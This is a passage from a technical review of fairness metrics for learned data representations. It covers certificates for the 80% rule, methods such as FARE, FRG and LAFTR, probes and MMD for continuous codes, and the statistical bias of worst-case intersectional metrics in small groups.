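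Group sizes do matter when they change the mix inside a larger group. In the gerrymandered code, the "hard-working" class includes 60% of white women and of non-white men, and 40% of non-white women and of white men. If the four groups are equal in size, the gender gap is zero. If four fifths of the women and four fifths of the men who apply for a loan are white, the rates become 56% for women and 44% for men. ε remains 0.405 because it depends only on the rates within the four groups, and it limits the ratio between the women's and men's rates whatever the mix.

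A change in base rates is harder to guard against. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens when an outcome becomes more common in one group while people with the outcome, and people without it, look the same as before. If π is the group's base rate,

acceptance rate = π × (true positive rate) + (1 − π) × (false positive rate)

The same formula gives the code rate of a class. Suppose an encoder puts 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people in a "high risk" class, and 10% of people in each of two groups are sick. The code rate is 26% in both groups. If the share of sick people in one group rises to 30%, that group's code rate rises to 38% with the same encoder.

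Asiaee and Aryan prove that parity can hold after such a change in the population only if the classifier is uninformative or both groups' acceptance rates happen to change by the same amount. Equalized odds still holds, because it compares people with the same outcome, but checking it requires labels. An owner who relies on parity has to measure the code rates again after each change.

### Certifying the 80% rule

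Even in a stable population, the owner can only estimate the code rates from a sample, so a certificate has to give a limit that allows for sampling error.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues made an early attempt, dealing with ratios, in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014). They asked whether an auditor could clear a hidden decision procedure by examining only the data it uses. (The published version, from 2015, is the source of the definition of disparate impact that Watkins and colleagues criticise.) The auditor tries to predict people's groups from the data and computes the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates in the two groups and is 50% for guessing.

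The link to the 80% rule takes three steps:

1. Suppose a decision accepts a share β of the minority and 1.25β of the majority, which puts it exactly at the 80% threshold.
2. Guess that everyone it accepts belongs to the majority and everyone it rejects to the minority.
3. The guess is wrong for β of the minority and 1 − 1.25β of the majority. The average is ½ − β/8.

Any decision that breaks the rule can therefore be used to predict group membership with a balanced error below ½ − β/8. If no predictor has an error that low, no decision with this β breaks the rule. For a β of 40%, the threshold is 45%. In terms of total variation distance, the code passes if the distance is below β/4.

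Feldman and colleagues note that the test becomes uninformative as β approaches zero, because the threshold approaches 50%. A related problem affects codes with many uses, because β is estimated from the data but a later decision may accept far fewer people. Suppose class 1 of a two-class code contains 5% of the minority and 10% of the majority. The total variation distance is 0.05, which passes the test easily if β is 40%. But a lender that accepts only class 1 accepts the minority at 50% of the majority's rate. Checking ε would reveal this disparity, since ε is at least ln 2.

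The certificate also depends on the auditor having the best possible predictor, because a weak one makes the data look safer than they are. Feldman and colleagues used a support vector machine, a standard classifier, adapted to minimise balanced error. They tested it on Adult, 1,000 German credit records and the exam results of 118 firefighters, using the original data and 20 altered versions of each. A few cases passed the test when they should have failed, all of them very close to the threshold.

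### Certificates for a finite set of cells

FARE, by Jovanović and colleagues, avoids the need for a best predictor by limiting the encoder to a finite number of codes. The encoder is a decision tree that sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they are older than 24, and gives everyone in the same cell the same code. Training picks questions that separate people by outcome while keeping the groups mixed.

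With finitely many cells, the best predictor of group is known: in each cell, guess the group with the higher code rate. The only uncertainty is about the rates, and FARE limits it in three steps:

1. Estimate each group's share of the population, with a margin of error.
2. For each cell, use people held out from training to find the range of group mixes that fits the counts, and take the worst end of the range. With 50 women among 100 people, a 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. With 5,000 among 10,000, it runs from 49% to 51%.
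3. Average these worst cases over the cells, using a further held-out set to measure how common each cell is, and add a margin for error in the average.

The result is a 95% confidence upper limit on the total variation distance, and therefore on the parity gap of every downstream classifier whose only input is the cell. FARE requires independent samples from the population in which people will use the code. The limit holds for any data distribution and any type of classifier.

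On the Heritage Health data, with age as the protected attribute, a classifier trained on one of FARE's codes had an accuracy of 79.3% and a gap of 26.2 percentage points. The certificate limited the gap to 39.1 points, which is still far from parity. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same code, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below that limit.

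More cells usually make the certificate worse. These are results for a version of FARE tuned for accuracy:

| Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 8 | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 81.0% | 0.062 | 0.229 |
| 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

The measured gap falls while the certificate more than doubles. Smaller cells contain fewer people, which widens the intervals. Finer cells may also reveal more about people's groups. If so, part of the increase reflects a real risk, even though this classifier doesn't use that information. A version tuned for fairness had a certificate of only 0.082 with up to 50 cells, at an accuracy of 77.7%.

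The calculation works for other discrete codes. Jovanović and colleagues applied it to k-means, a standard clustering method, with between 2 and 500 clusters. The certificates were much worse than for FARE's trees, since k-means does not take fairness into account. Jovanović and colleagues exclude encoders that assign classes at random, such as Zemel and colleagues' prototypes. But the proof requires only independent pairs of a code and a group, so it should also cover codes with one sampled class per person, like those of Islam and colleagues.

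For more than two groups, FARE repeats the calculation for each pair and divides the permitted error among the pairs. Eight intersectional groups make 28 pairs, so the permitted error for each pair would fall from 5% to about 0.2%, which would widen the intervals.

### Choosing the limit in advance

FARE reports whatever limit a code turns out to have. Luo and colleagues instead let the user choose the largest acceptable parity gap and the acceptable probability of exceeding it. They call these ε and δ, but neither is the metric of that name used here. Their method, FRG, produces continuous codes in three stages:

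1. Using most of the training data, it learns an encoder that it expects to pass the final test.
2. It trains an adversary, a model that tries to predict people's groups from the code.
3. On data held back from both earlier stages, it computes an upper confidence limit on the gap in the adversary's predictions. If the limit is within the user's threshold, it returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

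If an encoder fails the test, FRG doesn't test another on the same data, because with enough attempts an unfair encoder would eventually pass by luck.

In experiments on Adult, Heritage Health and a newer census dataset, Luo and colleagues allowed a 10% probability of failure and trained each method 20 times per threshold. On Adult, the thresholds ran from 0.04 to 0.16. FRG kept the gap within the threshold in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. However, 20 runs are too few to measure a failure rate precisely. A method with a true failure rate of 20% would fail at most twice in about a fifth of such experiments. The consistent results across datasets and thresholds are more reassuring than any single result.

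FRG's guarantee depends on more assumptions than FARE's. Both need independent samples from an unchanging population, but FRG's statistical test also needs samples large enough for averages to be roughly normally distributed. More importantly, the proof assumes the adversary is the best possible. In practice the adversary is a trained neural network, and a better one could find a larger gap than the one FRG tested.

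FARE also met the thresholds in these experiments, but its certificates were often several times larger than the gap the user wanted, and later predictions tended to be less accurate than with FRG. FARE's calculation is still the better choice for a code with few classes and plenty of data, because it doesn't rely on an adversary. Neither method certifies a ratio, so a lender with a certified gap of 0.05 could accept 6% of one group and 1% of another.

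## How can continuous codes be tested?

Luo and colleagues certify codes that are vectors, as most learned codes are, and none of the four metrics applies directly to a vector. The metrics compare how often each code occurs in different groups, but two people rarely have exactly the same several hundred numbers. If the numbers are truly continuous, every exact vector has a rate of zero in every group, so the differences between rates are all 0 and the ratios are 0/0.

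The natural replacement for a code rate is a density, p(z | s), which describes how closely the vectors of group s are packed around the point z. Differential fairness then becomes the upper limit, over all points and pairs of groups, of

|ln p(z | s) − ln p(z | s′)|

This ε can be infinite even when the groups overlap almost completely. Suppose a code z is a single number that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and its mean is 0 for women and 0.1 for men. The total variation distance is only 0.04, so if there are as many women as men, the best possible guess of a person's gender from z is right 52% of the time. But the log ratio of the men's density to the women's is 0.1z − 0.005, which grows without limit as z increases, so extreme values that almost nobody has make ε infinite.

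For 95% of people in this example, the log ratio is between −0.2 and 0.2. Reporting that share, which resembles Molina and Loiseau's measure, would be more informative than reporting ε. But computing the share requires the densities, which are very hard to estimate for long vectors. Researchers instead cut the space into cells, measure how much the code depends on the attribute, or train classifiers on the code and check their decisions.

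### Cutting the space into cells

Once each vector belongs to a cell, the cells work as code classes and all four metrics apply. The results depend heavily on the cut. Here is the same one-number code, cut in three ways, for equal numbers of women and men:

| Cut | Cells | δ | γ | p%-rule value | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 0.05 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 92 | 0.08 |
| At every whole number from −2 to 2 | 6 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 79 | 0.24 |
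| At every half from −3 to 3 | 14 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 72 | 0.33 |

As the cells get smaller, the code looks fairer by δ and γ but less fair by the two ratio measures, the p%-rule value and ε. δ and γ fall because each cell contains fewer people, and the ratios get worse because the outer cells isolate the extreme values. The code passes the 80% threshold with two cells and fails it with six. Two published values are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same cells.

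A cut can also miss a difference entirely. Suppose a code is normally distributed with a mean of 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 for women and 2 for men. A cut at 0 puts half of each group on each side, so all four metrics show exact parity. Yet 32% of men and 5% of women have values more than 2 away from 0.

Regular grids are impractical for long vectors. With 50 numbers, splitting the range of each in two creates about a quadrillion cells, nearly all empty. A clustering method such as k-means, or the Gaussian mixture that Islam and colleagues fitted to numeric health data, produces a manageable number of cells, but those cells depend on the method, the number of clusters and sometimes the random seed.

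The problem disappears if the owner of the code releases only the cell, as in FARE, because the metrics are then computed on exactly what later models receive. If the owner releases the vectors, a good result for the cells doesn't limit what the vectors reveal within each cell.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) compares the groups' vectors without using cells. Its model receives the protected attribute separately, which discourages group information in the vector. Islam and colleagues adapted this model as GS-VFAE.

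Some group information can still leak into the vector, especially when the attribute is correlated with an outcome that the model also learns to predict. Louizos and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of vectors within and between groups:

MMD = (average similarity of two women) + (average similarity of two men) − 2 × (average similarity of a woman and a man)

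The similarity of two vectors is e^(−c × d²), where d is the distance between them and c is a constant the user chooses. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and distant ones have a similarity near 0. With unlimited data, an MMD based on this similarity is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it would detect the difference in spread that the cut at 0 missed. For more than two groups, Louizos and colleagues compare each group's vectors with everyone's and sum the results. The same calculation would work for intersectional groups.

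The size of an MMD is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the code. Suppose every woman's code is 0 and every man's is 1. With c = 1, the similarity between a woman's code and a man's is 0.37, so the MMD is 1.26. If the encoder divides all its outputs by 10, the similarity rises to 0.99 and the MMD falls to 0.02, even though the code still reveals everyone's gender.

### Probes and adversaries

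A probe is a classifier trained to predict people's groups from their codes. If its accuracy, averaged over two groups, is 58%, the total variation distance between the groups' codes is at least 0.16, apart from sampling error. But a probe can't rule out a larger distance, because a better probe might be more accurate.

Louizos and colleagues tested codes with two probes, logistic regression (linear) and a random forest (non-linear). On Adult, the prototype codes of Zemel and colleagues allowed the most accurate predictions with the least discrimination, but the random forest could still predict group membership from them. On the Heritage Health data, only the random forest predicted group membership better than chance from the prototype codes and from those of the variational fair autoencoder, so logistic regression alone would have missed the group information in both.

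A linear probe is bound to fail in some cases. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses LEACE, a method that changes vectors as little as possible to make the average vector equal in two groups. A logistic regression fully trained on the changed vectors then gives everyone in that data the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. This result follows from the method and is not evidence that the group information is gone. In the example where men's codes have twice the spread of women's, the means are also equal, yet a probe that uses the distance from zero is right 66% of the time.

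He and colleagues also show that a probe can fail on the whole population while the attribute remains detectable within parts of it. They study chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube. Here are invented averages for one number in the code:

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 3 | 0 |
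| No collapsed lung | 8 | 5 |

If 80% of patients with a tube and 20% of those without one have a collapsed lung, the code's average is 4 with or without a tube. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the code still differs by 3 between those with and without a tube, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can use it to infer tube status. In the real data, an attack on the erased codes did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, although tube status was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The same could happen with gender within racial groups, so probing for gender and race separately is not an intersectional test.

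An encoder can also train against a probe, which researchers then call an adversary. Madras and colleagues used this approach in their model, LAFTR. The encoder tries to keep information that is useful for prediction or reconstruction while making the adversary's guesses worse, and the two take turns to improve. The adversary maximises

(accuracy in group 1) + (accuracy in group 2) − 1

The best possible adversary's score equals the total variation distance between the groups' codes, which is an upper bound on the parity gap of every downstream classifier. Averaging over groups matters when they differ in size. If 90% of people are men, an adversary that always guesses "man" is right 90% of the time but scores 0 on this formula.

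As with FRG, the limit holds only for the best possible adversary. Madras and colleagues strengthen their adversary by giving it the code itself. Some earlier adversaries received only a classifier's predictions, which contain less information.

Their results on the Heritage Health data show how much conclusions drawn from MMD and from a probe can differ. The protected attribute is whether a patient is over 70, and always guessing the larger age group would be right about 74% of the time.

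| Training method | MMD | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 0.011 | 78.7% |
| Fairness penalty on predictions | 0.0014 | 78.4% |
| Adversary that receives only predictions and outcomes | 0.000034 | 78.7% |
| LAFTR | 0.000027 | 76.1% |

The third method reduced MMD by a factor of more than 300 without making age any harder to predict. LAFTR's MMD was only slightly lower than the third method's, but its probe accuracy was clearly lower, though still a little above 74%. An MMD close to zero is therefore weak evidence of parity unless a strong probe also fails to predict the sensitive attribute.

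### Checking the decisions of downstream classifiers

The most direct test is to freeze the encoder, train ordinary classifiers on its codes, and measure the fairness of the classifiers' decisions. Each decision is a discrete class, so all four metrics can be computed. The results apply only to the classifiers and tasks tested.

Madras and colleagues tested one LAFTR encoder on ten tasks, each predicting whether a patient had filed a claim for a particular group of conditions. They measured unfairness as the gap in false positive rates between the age groups plus the gap in false negative rates. This sum was 0.019 for trauma and 0.439 for one group of metabolic conditions, although both classifiers used the same codes. LAFTR gave the fairest predictions on seven of the ten tasks. The sum for trauma was almost as low with the raw data (0.020), so testing only that task would have shown almost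 no unfairness with or without LAFTR.

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, applied this kind of test to combinations of attributes. Their model, FFVAE, reserves one number in the code for each protected attribute and uses the rest for everything else. Training rewards the model when:

- the code reconstructs the person's data well;
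- each reserved number predicts its own attribute;
- the reserved numbers are independent of each other and of the rest of the code.

A user can remove race by deleting the number reserved for it, or protect a combination such as non-white women by deleting the numbers for both race and gender. One encoder can therefore serve users who care about different groups, and it needs the attributes only during training.

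Creager and colleagues measured the parity gap between each group and everyone else. They first used artificial images in which a white object's shape was correlated with its horizontal position. When classifiers predicted position, FFVAE nearly eliminated the gap for shape with little loss of accuracy, while the other methods reduced it by at most about 0.05. For combinations of shape and size, FFVAE matched or beat the others almost everywhere.

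The results on real data were less consistent. For the data on 1,994 US communities, the protected attributes were the share of Black residents, their average income, and the share of residents who spoke little English. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the other methods at a given gap, but not for every combination of attributes. On the CelebA photographs, Creager and colleagues tested 12 combinations of two attributes. FFVAE outperformed the competing method at every gap size for men without glasses, but it produced no solution with a small gap for people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses. They conclude that no model did well across all subgroups in the real data.

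Correlated attributes probably explain part of this. If race and income are correlated, a number that perfectly records race can't be independent of one that perfectly records income. The training goals then conflict, and some information about one attribute may remain after the user deletes its number.

### Mutual information and one-to-one encoders

Mutual information measures all dependence between a code and a group, including the non-linear kind that a linear probe misses. It is the average, over people, of ln[p(z | s) / p(z)], where p(z) is the density in the whole population. It equals 0 exactly when the code is independent of the group, and it never exceeds ε, the largest log ratio between groups.

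Mutual information is an average, so it can be the same for a code that reveals a little about everyone and a code that reveals a lot about a few people. Suppose there are as many women as men, and one code puts 55% of women and 45% of men in the first of two classes. Another code reveals the gender of 0.7% of people with certainty and nothing about anyone else. Both have a mutual information of 0.005, but the total variation distance is 0.10 for the first code and 0.007 for the second, while ε is 0.20 for the first and infinite for the second. Converting other measures into limits on later decisions is generally difficult. Luo and colleagues considered using published formulas that limit the parity gap without an adversary, but found the limits typically too loose to be practical.

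Mutual information is also hard to estimate for vectors. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) recounts an earlier dispute over whether neural networks discard information about their inputs as they learn. Some studies had estimated mutual information by sorting the vectors into cells, and critics showed that the sorting itself could make information appear to be lost.

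Cerrato and colleagues apply the critics' reasoning to fairness:

1. If an encoder adds no noise and every layer is one-to-one, two people with different data always get different vectors.
2. Each vector therefore corresponds to one set of data, so in principle someone could work backwards from it.
3. The vector then contains exactly as much information about the person's group as the original data.

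Such an encoder can move women's and men's vectors very close together, which lowers MMD and makes a probe's task harder without changing the mutual information. An encoder can avoid this result by adding noise, rounding its outputs or assigning people to clusters. It can also use the common ReLU function, which turns every negative number into 0 and so can give different people the same vector.

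The theorem covers only encoders that keep everyone distinct, so it doesn't prove that every encoder without noise must fail. Cerrato and colleagues apply it more broadly, even to vectors shorter than the input, arguing that tanh, sigmoid and similar functions are one-to-one. But a layer also multiplies its inputs by weights, and weights of zero can delete an input.

The experiments are stronger evidence. Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, varying the weight on fairness from 0 to 1 in about 225,000 model fits. They then used automated machine learning, which tries many kinds of models and settings, to predict people's groups from the codes in another 110,000 fits.

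| Type of code | Methods | Could the software predict the group? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, without noise | An adversarial classifier, a normalizing flow, a network with an MMD penalty, and Zemel and colleagues' prototypes | Well above chance at many or all fairness weights |
| With noise or rounding | The variational fair autoencoder, a similar autoencoder, and two networks with binary codes | Close to chance at high fairness weights |

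Cerrato and colleagues present these results as curves for each dataset, without calculating an overall recovery rate. One of the binary networks adds no noise, so rounding alone can be enough. The prototypes appear in the first row because the software library supplied each person's probabilities instead of a sampled class. A ReLU version of the adversarial classifier also failed to remove group information consistently, even though the theorem doesn't apply to it, so being one-to-one is not the only cause of leakage. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* supports the finding that most well-known methods leave group information in the code.

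On COMPAS, the adversarial classifier made mostly fair decisions at high fairness weights, but its codes still contained information about ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues point out that when groups differ in the outcome, a classifier can look fair because it predicts badly. A more accurate classifier trained on the same codes might not look fair.

Variational autoencoders produce an average vector for each person and add noise to it. The noise protects people only if later users receive the noisy vector. Louizos and colleagues made predictions from the noisy vector because the noise reduced group information. Creager and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the average vectors were more accurate but had much larger parity gaps.

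### Intersectional tests of embeddings

No study appears to have reported ε or γ for the embeddings (continuous codes) of a language or recommendation model. Recent work usually tests embeddings for one attribute at a time, or tests a model's outputs across intersectional groups.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) takes the first approach. It examines vectors from GPT-2, BERT and Qwen2.5 using pairs of sentences that differ in one word or phrase, such as "man" and "woman" or "Christian student" and "Muslim student". There are 340 pairs each for gender, race, religion and age, but none for combinations of these attributes. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also treats gender and race separately, removing each from a different set of text embeddings. Before removal, a probe identified gender in short biographies with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a random baseline.

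*HInter* (2025) changes two or more attributes of a person in a text and checks whether a language model's answer changes. This can expose bias that changing a single attribute would miss. These tests measure answers, so they don't show how much group information the model's vectors contain.

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) modifies embeddings of images and text, then evaluates what a model does with them. It divides photographs of celebrities into four groups: older men, older women, younger men and younger women. This is a downstream test, so it covers only the tasks in the evaluation.

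Recommendation systems typically give each user an embedding and recommend items that match it. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) divides users by three attributes at once, which gives 12 groups in a film dataset, 36 in a job dataset and 29 in a music dataset. In the job and music test sets, the smallest group has only one user.

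## How far do the values depend on estimation?

All four metrics compare rates measured on a sample, so part of any published value depends on who was in the sample and how the researcher turned counts into rates. This problem is worse for smaller groups. If a group has only one member, its measured code rate in each class is 0% or 100%, whatever the encoder does with similar people.

### How small do the groups get?

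Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, counted the people in each group of the Adult data as they added protected attributes:

| Protected attributes | Groups | Median group size | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 14,719 | 9,216 |
| Gender, nationality | 4 | 5,195 | 963 |
| Gender, nationality, race | up to 20 | 172 | 5 |

Even among almost 30,000 people, the smallest group has at most five members. Islam and colleagues computed their four metrics on about half as many people. If they used the same categories, their smallest group may have had only two or three members.

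Suppose the encoder puts 20% of each group in some class. A sample of five people from one group will include nobody from that class 33% of the time. The measured ε is then infinite, although the true value is 0. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) describes the raw estimate as having infinite bias. Some possible samples give an infinite ε, so the average over all possible samples is infinite too.

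In the study that introduced differential fairness, Foulds and colleagues say that the uses they intend for it often involve only 4 to 32 groups, and that enough data on each group is often easy to get. The Adult counts show that some groups can have too little data even when there are only 20.

### Smoothing and the choice of α

The usual way to keep ε finite is to add a constant α to every count:

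smoothed rate = (N_zs + α) / (N_s + Kα)

N_s is the number of people in group s, N_zs is the number of them in class z, and K is the number of classes. With α = 1 and three classes, this adds three imaginary people to every group, one in each class. In Bayesian terms, α expresses a prior belief that the classes are equally common.

For a small group, this belief can outweigh the data. Suppose a code has three classes, and one of them contains 20% of a large group and none of the ten people in a small group. These are the results for that class:

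| α | Smoothed rate, small group | Gap | Lower ÷ higher | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.5% | 5.30 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.19 | 4.9% | 3.03 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.12 | 38% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 25.0% | 0.05 | 80% | 0.22 |

The data are the same in every row, but ε ranges from 0.22 to 5.30. With α = 10, the small group appears to be in the class more often than the large one. The data are weak evidence, since a group of ten with a true rate of 20% would have nobody in the class 11% of the time. The gap is less sensitive to α, at least for values up to 1. If the small group is ten people out of 10,000, it contributes at most 0.0002 to γ for any α.

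Morina and colleagues prove that the smoothed ε approaches the true value as the dataset grows, whatever the value of α. They consider α hard to choose for small datasets, because a large value distorts the rates and a small one leaves the problem unsolved. In their audit of a classifier on Adult, they report an ε of about 8.14 for false positive rates across gender, age and race, which means one group's estimated rate is over 3,400 times another's. This is more likely to come from a group with almost no recorded false positives than from a true ratio of that size.

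Molina and Loiseau find that α almost completely determines the smoothed ε when there are many groups and little data. Němeček and colleagues cite this result when they call ε uninformative for many protected attributes.

Smoothing also gives a group with no members a rate of 1/K for every class. This can raise ε, although Molina and Loiseau write that an empty group doesn't affect it. For example, if a three-class code puts 20% of every other group in some class, an empty group's rate of 33% raises ε to at least 0.51. An auditor can prevent this by leaving empty groups out. The more serious problem, which Molina and Loiseau do point out, is that the worst-treated group may be missing from the sample.

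*Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) takes the prior from reference groups instead of assuming that all classes are equally common. In the worked example, adding three imaginary people who follow the large group's rates would make the small group's rate 0.6/13, or 4.6%, and ε would be 1.47. This kind of prior assumes that a small group resembles the reference group until the data show otherwise, so it can hide a real disparity.

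### Soft and hard counts

When an encoder outputs class probabilities, there are two ways to count the people in each class. Hard counts assign each person entirely to their most likely class. Soft counts add up the probabilities, so a person with a 70% chance of class 1 adds 0.7 to that class and a total of 0.3 to the others. Foulds and colleagues recommend soft counts when nearly everyone falls into one class, because ε calculated from hard counts is then unstable. Soft counts also change smoothly during training, which a penalty on ε requires.

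The choice can matter more than the fairness method. Foulds and colleagues measured the classifiers they trained against ε and γ both ways. These are the results for predicting high income on Adult:

| Classifier | Accuracy | ε, soft | ε, hard | γ, soft | γ, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for ε = 0 | 81.1% | 0.428 | 1.602 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Trained for ε = 0.223 (the 80% level) | 82.3% | 0.379 | 1.676 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
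| Trained for γ = 0 | 83.5% | 1.334 | 1.843 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Ordinary | 83.9% | 1.646 | 2.115 | 0.041 | 0.040 |

The largest ratio between groups for the first classifier is about 1.5 by soft counts and about 5 by hard counts. Training for ε = 0 reduces ε by 74% on soft counts but only 24% on hard counts, compared with the ordinary classifier. Of the two classifiers trained on ε, the one with the 80% target is fairer by soft counts but less fair by hard counts.

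This is partly because the penalty used soft counts, so training directly reduced the disparity in probabilities rather than in decisions. High incomes are also rare in some groups. Morina and colleagues report rates of 30% for white men and 6% for black women in these data. A classifier can give a group an average probability of 10% and still predict a high income for almost none of its members, which makes the ratio of hard rates extreme.

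On COMPAS, the classifier trained for ε = 0 has similar values on soft and hard counts (0.180 and 0.207), but the values for the one trained for the 80% level differ much more (0.281 and 0.671). γ is higher on hard counts for every COMPAS classifier and lower for every Adult classifier, so no fixed factor converts soft-count values into hard-count values.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves this for gaps between groups in yes-or-no decisions. If everyone in one group has a probability of 45% and everyone in another has 55%, the soft gap is 0.10 but the hard gap is 1. If the probabilities are 51% and 99%, the soft gap is 0.48 and the hard gap is 0. For training, the paper proposes passing each probability p through a steep curve, 1/(1 + e^(−(p − 0.5)/τ)), before adding up. With τ = 0.02, probabilities of 45% and 55% become about 8% and 92%, so the soft gap rises to 0.85, much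 closer to the hard gap, and still changes smoothly with the model.

For a latent code, the right count is still the one that matches what later models receive.

### Why worst-case values are too high

Even with the right kind of count, a maximum over many noisy rates tends to exceed the true maximum. Suppose a class contains exactly 20% of each of eight intersectional groups, defined by three two-valued attributes, and the sample has 50 people from each. Chance alone will typically push the highest measured rate up to about 28% and the lowest down to about 12%. The metrics pick out these extremes. Typical results for this class are:

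| Metric | True value | Typical measured value |
|---|---|---|
| ε, eight groups | 0 | 0.85 |
| p%-rule, one attribute | 100 | 85 |
| δ, one attribute | 0 | 0.03 |
| γ, eight groups | 0 | 0.012 |

ε suffers most because it uses the smallest groups and the log ratio grows quickly as the lowest rate approaches zero. In this example, a perfectly fair code falls far short of the 80% level for ε. The p%-rule is also a ratio, but each side of a single attribute has 200 people. δ uses the same large groups and doesn't divide by a small rate. γ suffers least, since its weight on group size reduces the error in small groups. Worst-class reporting makes the problem worse for all four, because it takes a further maximum over the classes.

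In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show this upward bias for the largest difference between groups, the largest ratio, the largest distance from the average and several other measures. They simulated 5,000 people, split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Every measure was too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups.

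Chance differences between small groups can inflate δ, which can distort comparisons between attributes. A model might seem less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands only because the language groups are smaller. Similarly, chance can inflate δ more for five racial categories than for two genders. The inflation matters more for fair codes than for unfair ones, because a group that really is far from the rest usually determines the maximum anyway.

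### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap is a common way to show uncertainty. The auditor resamples the data with replacement, computes the metric, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval.

For worst-case metrics, this interval can miss the true value almost every time. The original sample exaggerates the differences between groups, and each bootstrap sample adds more noise. Lum and colleagues studied the problem using the variance of rates across groups, because its bias has a simple formula. With 100 groups of 50 people and a true rate of 80% in each, the true variance is 0. Sampling noise adds 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032 to the measured variance, so subtracting that amount removes the bias. A bootstrap sample contains this noise twice, so the correction must be about twice as large.

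They tested 95% intervals on 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting, with groups of equal and unequal size. The intervals included the true variance this often:

| Estimate | Groups truly equal | Groups truly different |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0% | 10–15% |
| Corrected once | 0% | 60–68% |
| Corrected twice | 99–100% | 93–95% |

The correction can change the conclusion about a real model. For an income classifier on the Adult dataset, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates by race and by age, but the twice-corrected intervals included zero.

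However, variance averages over all groups, so it doesn't single out the worst-treated one. If one group in 100 fares badly, the variance may hardly change. Lum and colleagues derive no similar correction for the largest gap or ratio, so their method doesn't correct ε, δ or the p%-rule value.

Morina and colleagues bootstrapped ε itself. In their simulation, one of six groups made up 5% of the data and the true ε was 2.94. On small datasets, the bootstrap was slightly less accurate than a single smoothed estimate. They explain that a bootstrap sample sometimes contains nobody from the small group, and α then determines the result.

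### Sharing information between groups

Foulds and colleagues instead use data on larger groups to estimate the rates of small ones. Their preferred model, a hierarchical logistic regression, predicts each group's rate from separate effects for each attribute value, such as being a woman or being Black. The estimate can depart from this prediction if the group has enough data to justify it. Bayesian inference gives a range of plausible values for each rate.

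To test this, they estimated ε from 1% of the data and compared the results with estimates from all of it. These are the average errors in ε:

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Smoothed counts | 0.740 | 0.485 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.341 | 0.393 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.210 | 0.884 |

The two logistic models did better than both kinds of counting on both datasets, but the neural network did worse than raw counts, so using a model doesn't always help. The reference values are also estimates, because Foulds and colleagues used the median result of all the models on the full data. In a separate test on partly artificial data with a known ε, the hierarchical model and an average of several models came closest to the true value overall.

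The drawback is that the model estimates a small group's rate mostly from other groups. In the gerrymandered code, the rate is 50% for women, men, white people and non-white people, so the separate effects predict 50% for everyone. If non-white women had a true rate of 40% but only five members in the sample, the estimate would stay close to 50%, and the kind of disparity an intersectional metric is meant to find would nearly disappear. Morina and colleagues add that the hierarchical approach needs careful tuning and more computation than their own methods.

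Molina and Loiseau identify a case in which an auditor needs no data on small groups. If the protected attributes are independent of each other, both in the whole population and within each code class, the auditor can add up the largest log ratios for each attribute in a class, and the highest total for any class is the intersectional ε. For example, if the worst ratios for race and for gender are both 80% in the same class, the intersectional ratio in that class is 64%. They say that real data almost never meet these conditions exactly. They also derive limits for data that don't, but these hold for most comparisons between people and not for the worst one.

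Researchers also disagree about how to turn a range of plausible rates into one value of ε. Morina and colleagues use a simpler Bayesian model that treats each group separately. They draw many sets of plausible rates, compute ε for each set and average the results. This had the lowest error in their simulation. Foulds and colleagues found that the median ε across such draws was sometimes far from the truth, and that averaging the rates first and computing ε once worked better. The second approach seems safer near parity, because each draw adds noise that inflates ε. Morina and colleagues' simulation has a true ratio of 19 between the extreme groups, so it is a poor guide to nearly fair codes.

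### Leaving out, merging or testing small groups

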